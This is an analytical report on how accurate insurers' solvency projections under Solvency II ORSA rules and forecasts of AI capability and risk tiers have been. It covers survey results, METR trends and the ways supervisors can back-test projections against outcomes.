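The small error in the first row is realistic for an insurer with many similar policies and a long record of losses. The yearly cost of fires in a million houses is fairly stable, even though a single fire is unpredictable. Most of the policies that will produce next year's claims already exist, as do most of a life insurer's obligations. If the insurer also keeps its strategy and dividend policy steady, large parts of the projection barely change.

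Past losses are a poor guide when prices change quickly, though. Italian insurers traditionally base premiums on past claims, which delays premium increases by several months to a year. They also underestimated at first how long 2022's inflation would last. Motor premiums rose 6.1% in 2023 and 7.2% in 2024, which did not fully offset the higher claims.

Before reinsurance, the combined ratio of Italian non-life insurers (claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums) was 105.4% in 2023 and 91.5% in 2024. An insurer with €300 million in premiums would lose €16 million at the first ratio and earn €26 million at the second, before investment income. A plan written in 2021 that assumed a steady 95% would have been too optimistic for 2023 and too pessimistic for 2024.

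An insurer's model could correctly predict the number of surrenders but miss the amount paid out by a wide margin, because a few large policies can account for much of the money. In 2023, Italian policies with reserves above €500,000 made up only 1% of surrendered contracts but 29% of the money paid out.

Sales of new policies are less certain than claims on existing ones. A company that sells more than planned needs more capital straight away, but the profits arrive over several years, so strong sales can push the ratio below the projection. This would appear in the table as faster growth of the SCR.

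Market movements cause the largest single-year misses, but they can go in either direction, and supervisors shouldn't expect insurers to predict them. Optimistic planning is probably the more important cause of persistent bias, because it pushes projections the same way every year. The PRA found that many firms don't distinguish between an ambitious business plan and the best estimate of profit that a capital model needs. A plan can usefully set a target that managers have a one-in-three chance of reaching, but a solvency projection that uses the same figure will be too high in two years out of three.

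Insurers would see the bias if they compared each year's result with the plan, but the PRA found that some firms did too little of this. An insurer that planned a profit of €50 million each year and earned €30 million, €35 million and €28 million in the last three years has good reason to lower next year's estimate. Without the comparison, it could use €50 million again in its next ORSA.

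## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

National supervisors hold years of insurers' projections, while the AI Office has only begun to collect developers' risk-tier estimates, and none of them has a published outcome yet. But outsiders such as biologists, AI researchers and skilled amateur forecasters have made many similar forecasts. They have predicted test scores, companies' own risk ratings and what people can do with AI's help, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

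These forecasters did not have the internal test results and training plans that a developer has. A developer should forecast better, at least for its next model, but inside knowledge does not guarantee accuracy. Anthropic has told investors that it once recognised an acceleration in its own development only after it had happened.

### Forecasts of risk levels

The study closest to a risk-tier forecast is a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The median respondent expected this only after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, so the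 median forecast was more than five years too late.

Most experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* expected the capabilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040. In the months after the survey, o3 reached one of them. The abstract's wording, that models "have already crossed" the threshold, could suggest that this happened before the experts answered, but the survey came first. The experts probably also underestimated how soon models would give strong answers to long-form questions on biological threats, which the institute thinks models had achieved.

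The timing error also affects estimates of risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which it did within months. Anyone who used the 0.3% figure was therefore relying on the experts' belief that this capability was still far off.

A larger group forecast a company's own risk ratings. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Under its 2023 policy, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and the organisers asked how likely each rating was to rise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers with what happened:

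| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

A standard way to score such forecasts is to average the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Lower scores are better. For the three questions with an outcome, the gaps are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.35, so the score is 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The respondents showed no sign of skill, but three related questions about one company are too few to show that they had none.

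The forecasts on the weapons question were wrong partly because of how respondents read the definition. A model was rated high if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or meaningfully helped people with basic training to create a threat. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent anything novel, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated how much models could help people with basic training, and that help was enough for the higher rating.

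All three outcomes also depended on OpenAI's judgment, and in biology the company first raised its rating only as a precaution. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the science but wrong about the rating. Some respondents' probabilities were too low partly because they expected OpenAI to be reluctant to raise its ratings.

Forecasts about Anthropic's thresholds have the same difficulty. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2025), predictions from only two forecasters gave estimated dates of 14 August 2027 for Anthropic's first report of a system at Level 4 of AI research ability and 22 February 2028 for Level 5. In November 2026, nine months before the earlier date, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated research threshold, but it named no model. Whether the forecasts were too late depends on whether a declaration about the company counts as a report about a system.

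FutureSearch, which produces forecasts with AI, estimated a 78% chance that Anthropic will make a formal determination about a next-tier threshold before 21 May 2027. It excluded the November declaration because the question requires a statement about a model or the activation of next-tier safeguards. It considered activating the safeguards the most likely route, so the 78% is mostly a forecast of what Anthropic will announce, and much less of what a model will be able to do.

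### Test scores a year ahead

The 421 respondents did much better on benchmarks. They predicted the best score on five tests at the end of 2025, and some of them also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result:

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
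| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The shares in the last column average 81%, almost exactly what good calibration requires. But only 36% to 39% of the people who answered these questions gave a usable range. There were also only five outcomes, so a surprise on one test made many ranges fail at once.

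The one large miss was on Cybench, the test most relevant to a cyber tier. The score rose by 47 points, while the median respondent had expected 27. If progress was steady, models reached the forecast level after about seven months instead of twelve. Epoch AI suggests the forecasts were too low because some respondents went by how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

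The respondents also reacted strongly to news. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, while the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it.

Most of the respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about AI progress. Their record may not carry over to a typical panel of experts, as the virology result suggests. However, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected them later.

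Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. The organisers ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, AI's usefulness and public opinion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The answers cannot be fully scored until the year ends.

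*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to follow expert opinion over several years. By November the panel had completed three rounds, covering general AI progress, scientific discovery, and the adoption and social effects of AI. It is too new to have much of a record, but two disputes about it show how easily people misread such surveys.

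The Forecasting Research Institute's first report presented answers about future scenarios as probabilities. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the institute had not asked respondents for probabilities, and the institute changed the wording. A second dispute followed the fifth round, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on a forecasting test by 2028. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary differed greatly from the full report. Anyone who checks a forecast later needs the original question as well as the published number.

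### METR's task-length trend

Developers who extend a trend in task length are likely to start from METR's. In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models complete half the time had doubled every seven months. It added that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but this was based on only six models. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR later fitted new trend lines to models from 2024 and 2025 and found a doubling time of about 3.5 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

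A model released since then provides a rough check. METR had put the best model of February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about one hour. The table shows where each doubling time would lead a year later:

| Doubling time | Expected task length in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's main estimate in 2025) | 3.3 hours |
| 5 months (slow end of the faster range) | 5.3 hours |
| 3.5 months (revised estimate) | 10.8 hours |
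| 3 months (fast end of the faster range) | 16 hours |

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours that month. On the seven-month line, a model would have reached that length around May 2027, so the main estimate was about 15 months too late after only one year. The result did fall within the tentative range of three to five months. A developer that gives the AI Office only its preferred trend would leave out the kind of alternative that was right here.

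The 14.5 hours is uncertain because METR had few tasks that long. In November 2026 it released an updated version with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Comparing the newest models with the old line therefore involves some guesswork.

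Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the fourth, based on a machine learning test called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted the data best. Models get only five attempts on that test and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on such conditions. A developer that applies the trend from software tasks to its biology tier could therefore be assuming an acceleration that hasn't happened in biology.

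### The acceleration of 2026

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives the clearest example of a trend changing after people had fitted forecasts to it. After spending eleven weeks at the company and interviewing about 15 employees, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

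Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's calculation, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

If a developer expected in October 2025 to reach its next tier in 24 months at the old pace, it would need just under 13 months at 1.9 times that pace, and between 9 and 16 months across the confidence interval. A developer that reviewed its Framework only once a year could have almost reached the tier before it corrected the date.

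The figure of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and using models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says 1.9 may be higher than 1.4 because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. At 1.4 times the old pace, the example developer would need 17 months.

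Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with the Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. An outsider's trend line can therefore be out of date even when it includes every model on the market.

Mowshowitz also notes that many well-informed people were surprised, including METR's team. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would make AI's share about 1.7 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought causes other than AI had played a larger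 role in late 2025.

Data from OpenAI showed a sharper change in trend. A model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell at a rate of 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

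At the new rate, loss falls as much in about seven weeks as it used to in a year. If a developer had set a threshold 0.13 below the February 2026 loss, it would have been almost six years away on the old line and ten months away on the new one. But neither developers nor METR define risk tiers by loss, and there are two reasons to be careful about using this break as a guide to tiers.

The recent steep rise in AI capability may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. If the rise reflects OpenAI catching up, a forecaster who extends the trend would expect the next models too soon. Alternatively, AI may now be speeding up AI research, in which case the steep rise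 may continue. A few months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The second reason is that capability can change without a matching change in loss. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise solving problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that the later stage doesn't affect it.

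The two capability indices that METR compared with OpenAI's loss data show no similar break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the additional text they produce while working on a problem. The lack of a break is compatible with the doubling at Anthropic, because METR measured the doubling on Anthropic's own version of the index and included unreleased models. But the sevenfold figure should not go into a tier estimate as if capability were rising at that speed.

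### Forecasts that were too high

Most forecasting errors so far have been underestimates. The exceptions include the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which was seven points too high, and the forecast of public concern. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Forecasts of economic effects, by contrast, were too low. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year, but even tripling $6.4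 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much more work customers get done. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, which is slower growth than they reported for the year to March 2026. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of these numbers. Nobody will be able to check the forecast properly in 2027 if the only evidence is another round of self-reported estimates.

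The best-documented overestimate of AI capability was revealed by a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had the internet without AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

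Before the results came in, 77 forecasters had predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the predictions with the outcome:

| Median forecast | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

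If the 27% forecast had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. It is less clear that they were wrong about how much AI helps, because so few people finished in either group. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of its level without AI to raising it 2.6-fold, which includes the roughly twofold gain the superforecasters expected.

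Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made completing the core tasks about 1.3 times as likely, again with wide uncertainty. The virologists' two medians imply the same factor. Their errors were the largest in the table mainly because they misjudged how difficult the work is for beginners, and their view of AI's contribution may have been reasonable. But with only 17 virologists, the match could also be luck.

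The participants with AI did benefit in smaller ways. They got further than the others at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. A result from mid-2025 is also a weak guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

After learning the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of participants with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These numbers may be too low because people give a lot of weight to the latest result, which is also why the FrontierMath forecasts became too high after o3. The forecasters agreed closely, with the middle half of their 2026 answers between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes would fall within that range, so a repeat trial would be a hard test of their revised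 views.

### Test dates and real danger

Forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's two biology studies were wrong in opposite directions. In the first, experts expected models to match virologists on a written test more than five years later than they did. In the second, forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory, including novices with AI. The two groups were different, so the same people might not make both mistakes. But the results show that a model can match virologists on the test years earlier than expected without an equally large change in what its users can do.

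*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) presents evidence that AI can bring people with limited biology training up to expert level or beyond on tasks done on a computer. Gains were small in the laboratory trial, which also required participants to handle cells and equipment.

Whether a developer's forecast is more likely to be too late or too early therefore depends on how it defines the tier. METR's sample Framework ties the biological weapons tier to benchmark scores. A developer that does the same mainly risks forecasting too late a date, because test scores have repeatedly risen sooner than experts expected. If it defined the tier by novices' success in a laboratory, its date could just as easily be too early, judging by the forecasts for the 2025 trial.

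Automated research has a similar gap. METR found the doubling of pace on well-specified tasks, where a computer can check the answer. In its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. A developer with a tier for automated research could forecast the coding scores correctly and still be wrong by years about when models will be able to choose what to investigate.

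## How can a supervisor check an insurer's projection afterwards?

An insurer's projection is easier to check than a forecast of AI capability, because the insurer measures the outcome every year in the same way. The example insurer projected a solvency ratio of 147.6% for the end of year 1. At that date it has to calculate its actual own funds and SCR anyway, so its supervisor can compare the actual ratio with the projected one. Finding out why they differ takes more work, but the supervisor needs to know before relying on the next projection.

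Few insurers seem to make even the simple comparison of past projections with actual results. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Insurance Newsletter* (2021) describes a review of ORSA reports from the country's more important insurers, which found that few had considered how reliable their past projections were. Clarke, Glynn and Bowler (2024), consultants at Milliman, wrote in *10 years of ORSA* that they too had seen very few insurers do so.

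### What the supervisor has on file

According to EIOPA's explanatory text, an insurer should as a rule use the same reference date for the ORSA as for the SCR. Each ORSA therefore starts from the actual figures for a date that the previous one projected. If the insurer plans three years ahead, the supervisor eventually has projections of the same year-end made one, two and three years beforehand, and can see how quickly the error shrinks as the date approaches.

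The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) requires the ORSA report sent to the supervisor to include the results, the methods, the main assumptions and a comparison of overall solvency needs with own funds and the legal requirement. The insurer's internal record should contain more, including how the board challenged the assessment. If the projection proves wrong, the supervisor can check, for example, how managers answered a director who asked whether the sales target was realistic. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2016) suggests a log of key decisions, the documents behind them and follow-up actions for named people.

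The files make it possible to compare an insurer's last projection with the outcome, but EIOPA's 20 ORSA guidelines don't include an instruction for insurers to do this, so someone has to decide to do it.

From 2027, small and non-complex insurers will send new projections less often, and supervisors can approve a lower frequency for others under the European Commission's *Regolamento delegato (UE) 2026/269* (2026), the Italian text of an amendment to the 2015 regulation. To get this approval, an insurer must have a simple business model and, in general, no more than €12 billion of life insurance provisions or €2 billion of yearly non-life premiums. It must also exceed its SCR by an adequate margin, taking into account the solvency position in its medium-term capital plan. An over-optimistic plan might make that condition easier to meet, so a supervisor has good reason to compare the insurer's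 earlier plans with outcomes before agreeing.

### Splitting the gap between plan and outcome

Suppose the example insurer's actual ratio at the end of year 1 is 138.0%, which is 9.6 points below the plan and also below its board's limit of 140%. To find the causes, the insurer or its supervisor starts from last year's projection and replaces one planned figure at a time with the actual one:

| | Own funds (€ million) | SCR (€ million) | Solvency ratio | Change in points |
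|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's projection | 620 | 420 | 147.6% | |
| With actual market values | 599 | 420 | 142.6% | −5.0 |
| With actual new business as well | 599 | 429 | 139.6% | −3.0 |
| With the actual dividend as well | 592 | 429 | 138.0% | −1.6 |

Interest rates on corporate bonds unexpectedly rose by 0.24 percentage points relative to safe bonds, which cost the insurer €24 million. Its shareholdings did €3 million better than planned. Its insurance business grew by 13% instead of the planned 8%, which raised the SCR. The board paid a dividend of €37 million instead of €30 million. For simplicity, the capital for market risk stays as planned, and the profit on the extra policies arrives in later years.

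The three causes call for different responses. The 5.0 points are weak evidence of how well the insurer planned, unless the plan assumed unusually good markets. The 3.0 points come from a planning error, and if the business has outgrown its targets for several years, the insurer should assume faster growth in its next ORSA.

The remaining 1.6 points come from the board's decision to raise the dividend. The supervisor may want to ask why it did so in a year when the ratio was already falling below the insurer's own limit.

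The split depends slightly on the order of the steps. If the insurer entered the actual sales first, new business would account for 3.1 points and markets for 4.9. Using the same order every year avoids arguments about these differences.

### Wrong assumptions or a wrong model

An insurer can miss its projection because it put the wrong assumptions into its model or because the model miscalculated their effect. To tell which, the insurer reruns last year's unchanged model with the actual market values, sales and dividend. In the table above, the rerun gives 138.0%, the same as the outcome, so the whole gap came from the assumptions.

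Now suppose the insurer's model had a fault and assumed that corporate bonds lose only half as much value as they really do when their interest rates rise. Given the actual interest rates, it calculates a loss of €12 million on the bonds instead of €24 million:

| | Sound model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's projection | 147.6% | 147.6% |
| Same model with actual figures | 138.0% | 140.8% |
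| Outcome | 138.0% | 138.0% |
| Error from assumptions | 9.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Error from the model | 0 | 2.8 points |

In the insurer's stress test, the fault behind the 2.8 points would cut the projected loss on bonds from €50 million to €25 million, and the ratio after the stress would appear to be 115% instead of 109%. Supervisors can therefore use an ordinary year's results to find a fault that would matter most in a crisis.

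The rerun is useful even when the projected ratio was right. If the insurer had lost €21 million on its investments but gained the same amount from unusually low claims, its ratio would have been exactly 147.6%, and without the rerun the supervisor would have missed both errors.

The insurer may no longer have a working copy of last year's model. Clarke and colleagues report that many Irish insurers still rely on old projection models, mostly spreadsheets that combine figures from several other models and sometimes from several departments. The supervisor would have to ask for a frozen copy of the model and its data when the insurer submits the ORSA, because rebuilding them a year later could introduce new errors.

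Clarke and colleagues also doubt that a full reconciliation is usually worth the effort, because the reasons for a gap are varied and hard to disentangle. They would rather have insurers ask which events they failed to anticipate, such as the pandemic, which many missed, and save the detailed work for models that are materially wrong year after year or that use simplifications. That is a sensible priority for an insurer's board, but neither the board nor the supervisor can tell whether a model is wrong year after year unless someone at least roughly separates the causes of the gap each time.

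Changes in the law can also distort the comparison. The 2026 regulation should apply from 30 January 2027, together with the amended directive, according to the law firm Ashurst. One change reduces the risk margin, the part of technical provisions added to expected claims, by about 21%, with a further reduction for risks that decline over time. If the example insurer has a risk margin of €60 million, the 21% cut adds almost €13 million to its own funds and 3 points to its ratio. An outcome of 138% under the new rules would then correspond to 135% under the old ones, so the insurer would have missed a projection made under the old rules by 3 points more than it seemed. The supervisor needs the projection and the outcome on the same basis before splitting the gap between them.

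### What insurers must report about missed projections

Besides the ORSA report, insurers send their supervisor a regular supervisory report on their business, governance, risks and capital. Until the new rules apply, only the regular supervisory report must explain missed projections, and only some of them. Article 307 of the Delegated Regulation, reproduced on EIOPA's *Business and performance* page, requires an insurer to show its underwriting performance in each line of business "against projections" and give the main reasons for any deviations. Underwriting performance is the result from premiums, claims and expenses, so the supervisor would learn about unexpected claims but not necessarily about missed SCR projections.

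For capital, Article 311 requires insurers to report their expected own funds and expected SCR over the business planning period, according to EIOPA's *Capital management* page. It does not require them to explain why earlier capital projections were wrong. The example insurer would have to report its new projection but not explain the 9.6 points.

The 2026 regulation keeps most of the projections and drops the one explicit comparison:

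| In the regular supervisory report | Current rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriting performance compared with projections | Required | Not required |
| Reasons for material changes in underwriting since the previous period | Required | Required |
| Projected underwriting and investment performance | Required | Required |
| Projected own funds | Required | Required |
| Projected SCR | Required | Required unless it is in the ORSA report |

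Comparing an insurer's results with the previous period's is a poor substitute for comparing them with its projection. If an insurer planned to raise its underwriting profit from €20 million to €40 million and earned €21 million, its profit barely changed from the previous year but fell short of the plan by nearly half.

The deletion fits a wider effort to reduce paperwork, and EIOPA's *Final report on supervisory reporting and public disclosure requirements under Solvency II* (2026) refers to the Commission's aim of cutting reporting burdens by at least 25%. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the European Commission's 2015 regulation set a minimum of one full report every three years. Between full reports, insurers report only material changes, with their causes and effects.

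Under the new rules, supervisors can still require other regular information from insurers, so a national supervisor could ask for this comparison every year in a one-page table like the one above. Insurers will also have to send their reports, including the ORSA report, in a machine-readable format that software can search for text and numbers. A supervisor could then automatically extract the projected ratios from several years of reports and match them with the actual ones, as long as insurers present them consistently.

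### Duties to compare estimates with experience

EU law is stricter about some inputs to a projection than about the projection itself. Article 83 of the Solvency II directive requires insurers to regularly compare their best estimates of future claims, and the assumptions behind them, with experience. If the two differ systematically, the insurer must correct its methods or assumptions.

For example, a life insurer might assume that 5% of its customers cancel their policies each year, when 7%, 7.5% and 8% cancelled in the last three years. It would have to raise its estimate, and the higher figure would carry over into its next capital projection. But Article 83 doesn't cover future sales, dividends or growth in the SCR, which together accounted for almost half of the example insurer's gap.

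The European Commission's 2026 regulation strengthens this check a little. In the regular supervisory report, insurers will have to describe the most relevant assumptions behind their best estimates, how sensitive the estimates are to changes, and the results of any back-tests, which compare past estimates with what happened. Because the requirement says "any", an insurer could report that it has no such results.

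Article 124 of the directive also requires insurers that calculate their SCR with an internal model to validate the model regularly, including by testing its results against experience. Suppose a model estimates a one-in-ten chance of losing more than €80 million in a year. If the insurer lost more than that in four of the last ten years, the model is almost certainly too optimistic. If the model were correct and the years independent, a record that bad would occur only about 1% of the time. Such a test cannot check the model's estimate of the 1-in-200 loss.

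Article 123 comes closest to the split in the worked example. It requires these insurers to review the causes and sources of their profits and losses at least once a year and show how the model's risk categories explain them. The new regulation keeps the results in the regular supervisory report. A supervisor could learn from these results that bonds caused a €24 million loss, but would still have to look up what the plan had assumed.

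Insurers that use the standard formula don't have these extra duties. According to the Central Bank of Ireland, internal models accounted for only about 38% of the Irish insurance industry's total SCR at the end of 2020.

### Ireland's back-test and actuarial opinion

In its 2021 review, the Central Bank of Ireland compared the actual own funds and SCR of a sample of insurers with the base cases in their earlier ORSAs. The insurers tended to overestimate their future SCR and underestimate their future own funds, so their solvency ratios turned out better than projected. The bank suggested that they had expected too much new business and too little profit on it. It considered erring in this direction more prudent but still wanted insurers to compare actual with expected figures themselves.

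This is a rare published result of a supervisor checking ORSA projections against outcomes. UK supervisors have found the opposite, that insurers are too optimistic about profits. The Central Bank of Ireland did not say how many insurers it sampled or how large their errors were, so the finding does not justify a general correction to insurers' projections.

Optimism can affect a capital projection in either direction, because expecting too many sales lowers the projected ratio and expecting too much profit raises it. A supervisor who sees only that the actual ratio came out above the projection therefore can't conclude that the insurer plans cautiously.

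A supervisor can also detect a shared bias sooner than any single insurer can. An insurer whose errors were random and equally likely in either direction would still miss on the same side four years in a row one time in eight. Four years of errors from 50 insurers give the supervisor much more evidence. But a rise in interest rates affects all 50 at once, so the supervisor should first remove the market effect, as in the worked example. Otherwise, one unusual year could look like 50 separate mistakes.

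Ireland also requires a check before the outcome is known. Under its Domestic Actuarial Regime, the head of an insurer's actuarial function must give an opinion on "the appropriateness of the financial projections included in the ORSA" (quoted by Clarke and colleagues). EIOPA's guidelines require less of the actuarial function, whose contribution concerns technical provisions. Clarke and colleagues think the Irish rule probably led boards, which had tended to take the business plan as given, to discuss it more critically.

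The actuary's opinion concerns whether the projection was reasonable, and a reasonable projection can be wrong. The actuary could fairly have approved the example insurer's 147.6% without foreseeing the fall in bond prices. But if its insurance business had already grown by about 13% in each of the last three years, an actuary who accepted a projection of 8% without comment would need to explain why. A supervisor can therefore check the opinion as well as the projection by comparing last year's opinion with the split.

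The Irish rules may have changed since then, because the consultancy PwC noted that the Central Bank was reviewing the regime and that the timing of the actuaries' reports could change. The regime also requires a peer review of technical provisions every two, three or five years, depending on the insurer's importance. This gives the supervisor a second opinion on the largest item in most insurers' projections.

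### EIOPA's 2026 guidelines for supervisors

In February, EIOPA (2026) published a revision of its 2015 guidelines on the supervisory review process, which are addressed mainly to national supervisors. EIOPA's announcement lists new sections on business model analysis, joint on-site inspections, early intervention, recovery planning before a crisis, and insurers' conduct towards customers. It doesn't mention a duty to compare old ORSA projections with outcomes.

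Some of the additions could still help with such a comparison. Analysing a business model means asking where the insurer expects its profits to come from, and past misses are good evidence of whether that expectation is realistic. During an inspection, the supervisor can ask to see the model rerun instead of relying on a summary. EIOPA also added guidance on supervisory technology, the software supervisors use to process the information they receive. This software could match projections with outcomes across a whole market. How much of this happens will depend on each national supervisor.

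### Stresses, management actions and closed files

A supervisor can check the base case every year, but can check a stress projection only if something like the stress occurs. The example insurer's shares did slightly better than planned in year 1, so the supervisor can't use the outcome of 138% to check the 109% the insurer projected for a market fall.

A supervisor may wait years for a projected scenario to occur. If it has a 1-in-20 chance of occurring in any year, there is a 60% chance that it won't occur in the next ten. By the time it does, the insurer may have replaced it, since most Irish insurers review their scenarios every year, according to Clarke and colleagues. Rerunning the model in an ordinary year tests how it values shares and bonds after small price changes, but not effects that appear only after large losses, such as a smaller tax reduction in the SCR, a wave of cancellations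 or investors' refusal to lend.

Supervisors can learn a lot quickly from a real shock. In April 2021, EIOPA published a study that compared the pandemic's early effects on markets with what insurers' internal models had produced. Supervisors can find some faults without a shock. The Central Bank of Ireland found reverse stress tests that did not bring the insurer below its SCR, which defeats their purpose. It also found that many insurers assumed their parent group would rescue them, an assumption a supervisor can question at any time.

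Management actions can hide an error in the base case. If the example insurer had cancelled its dividend before the year-end, its own funds would have been €629 million and its ratio 146.6%, only one percentage point below the projection, even though the projection would have been just as wrong about markets and sales. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects ORSAs to show stress test results both before and after management actions. Supervisors can do the same with outcomes by first calculating what the ratio would have been with the planned dividend and without any new debt or emergency reinsurance.

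Outsiders can't do any of these checks with insurers' published yearly solvency reports. Under Article 297 of the Delegated Regulation, on EIOPA's *Capital management* page, a report must show own funds at the end of this year and the last, with an analysis of significant changes. From the example insurer's report, an investor or journalist could see that the ratio fell from 150% to 138%, but not that the insurer had planned for 147.6%. They might think the whole 12-point fall was unexpected, when the insurer had expected 2.4 points of it.

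## How can a supervisor check a risk-tier estimate afterwards?

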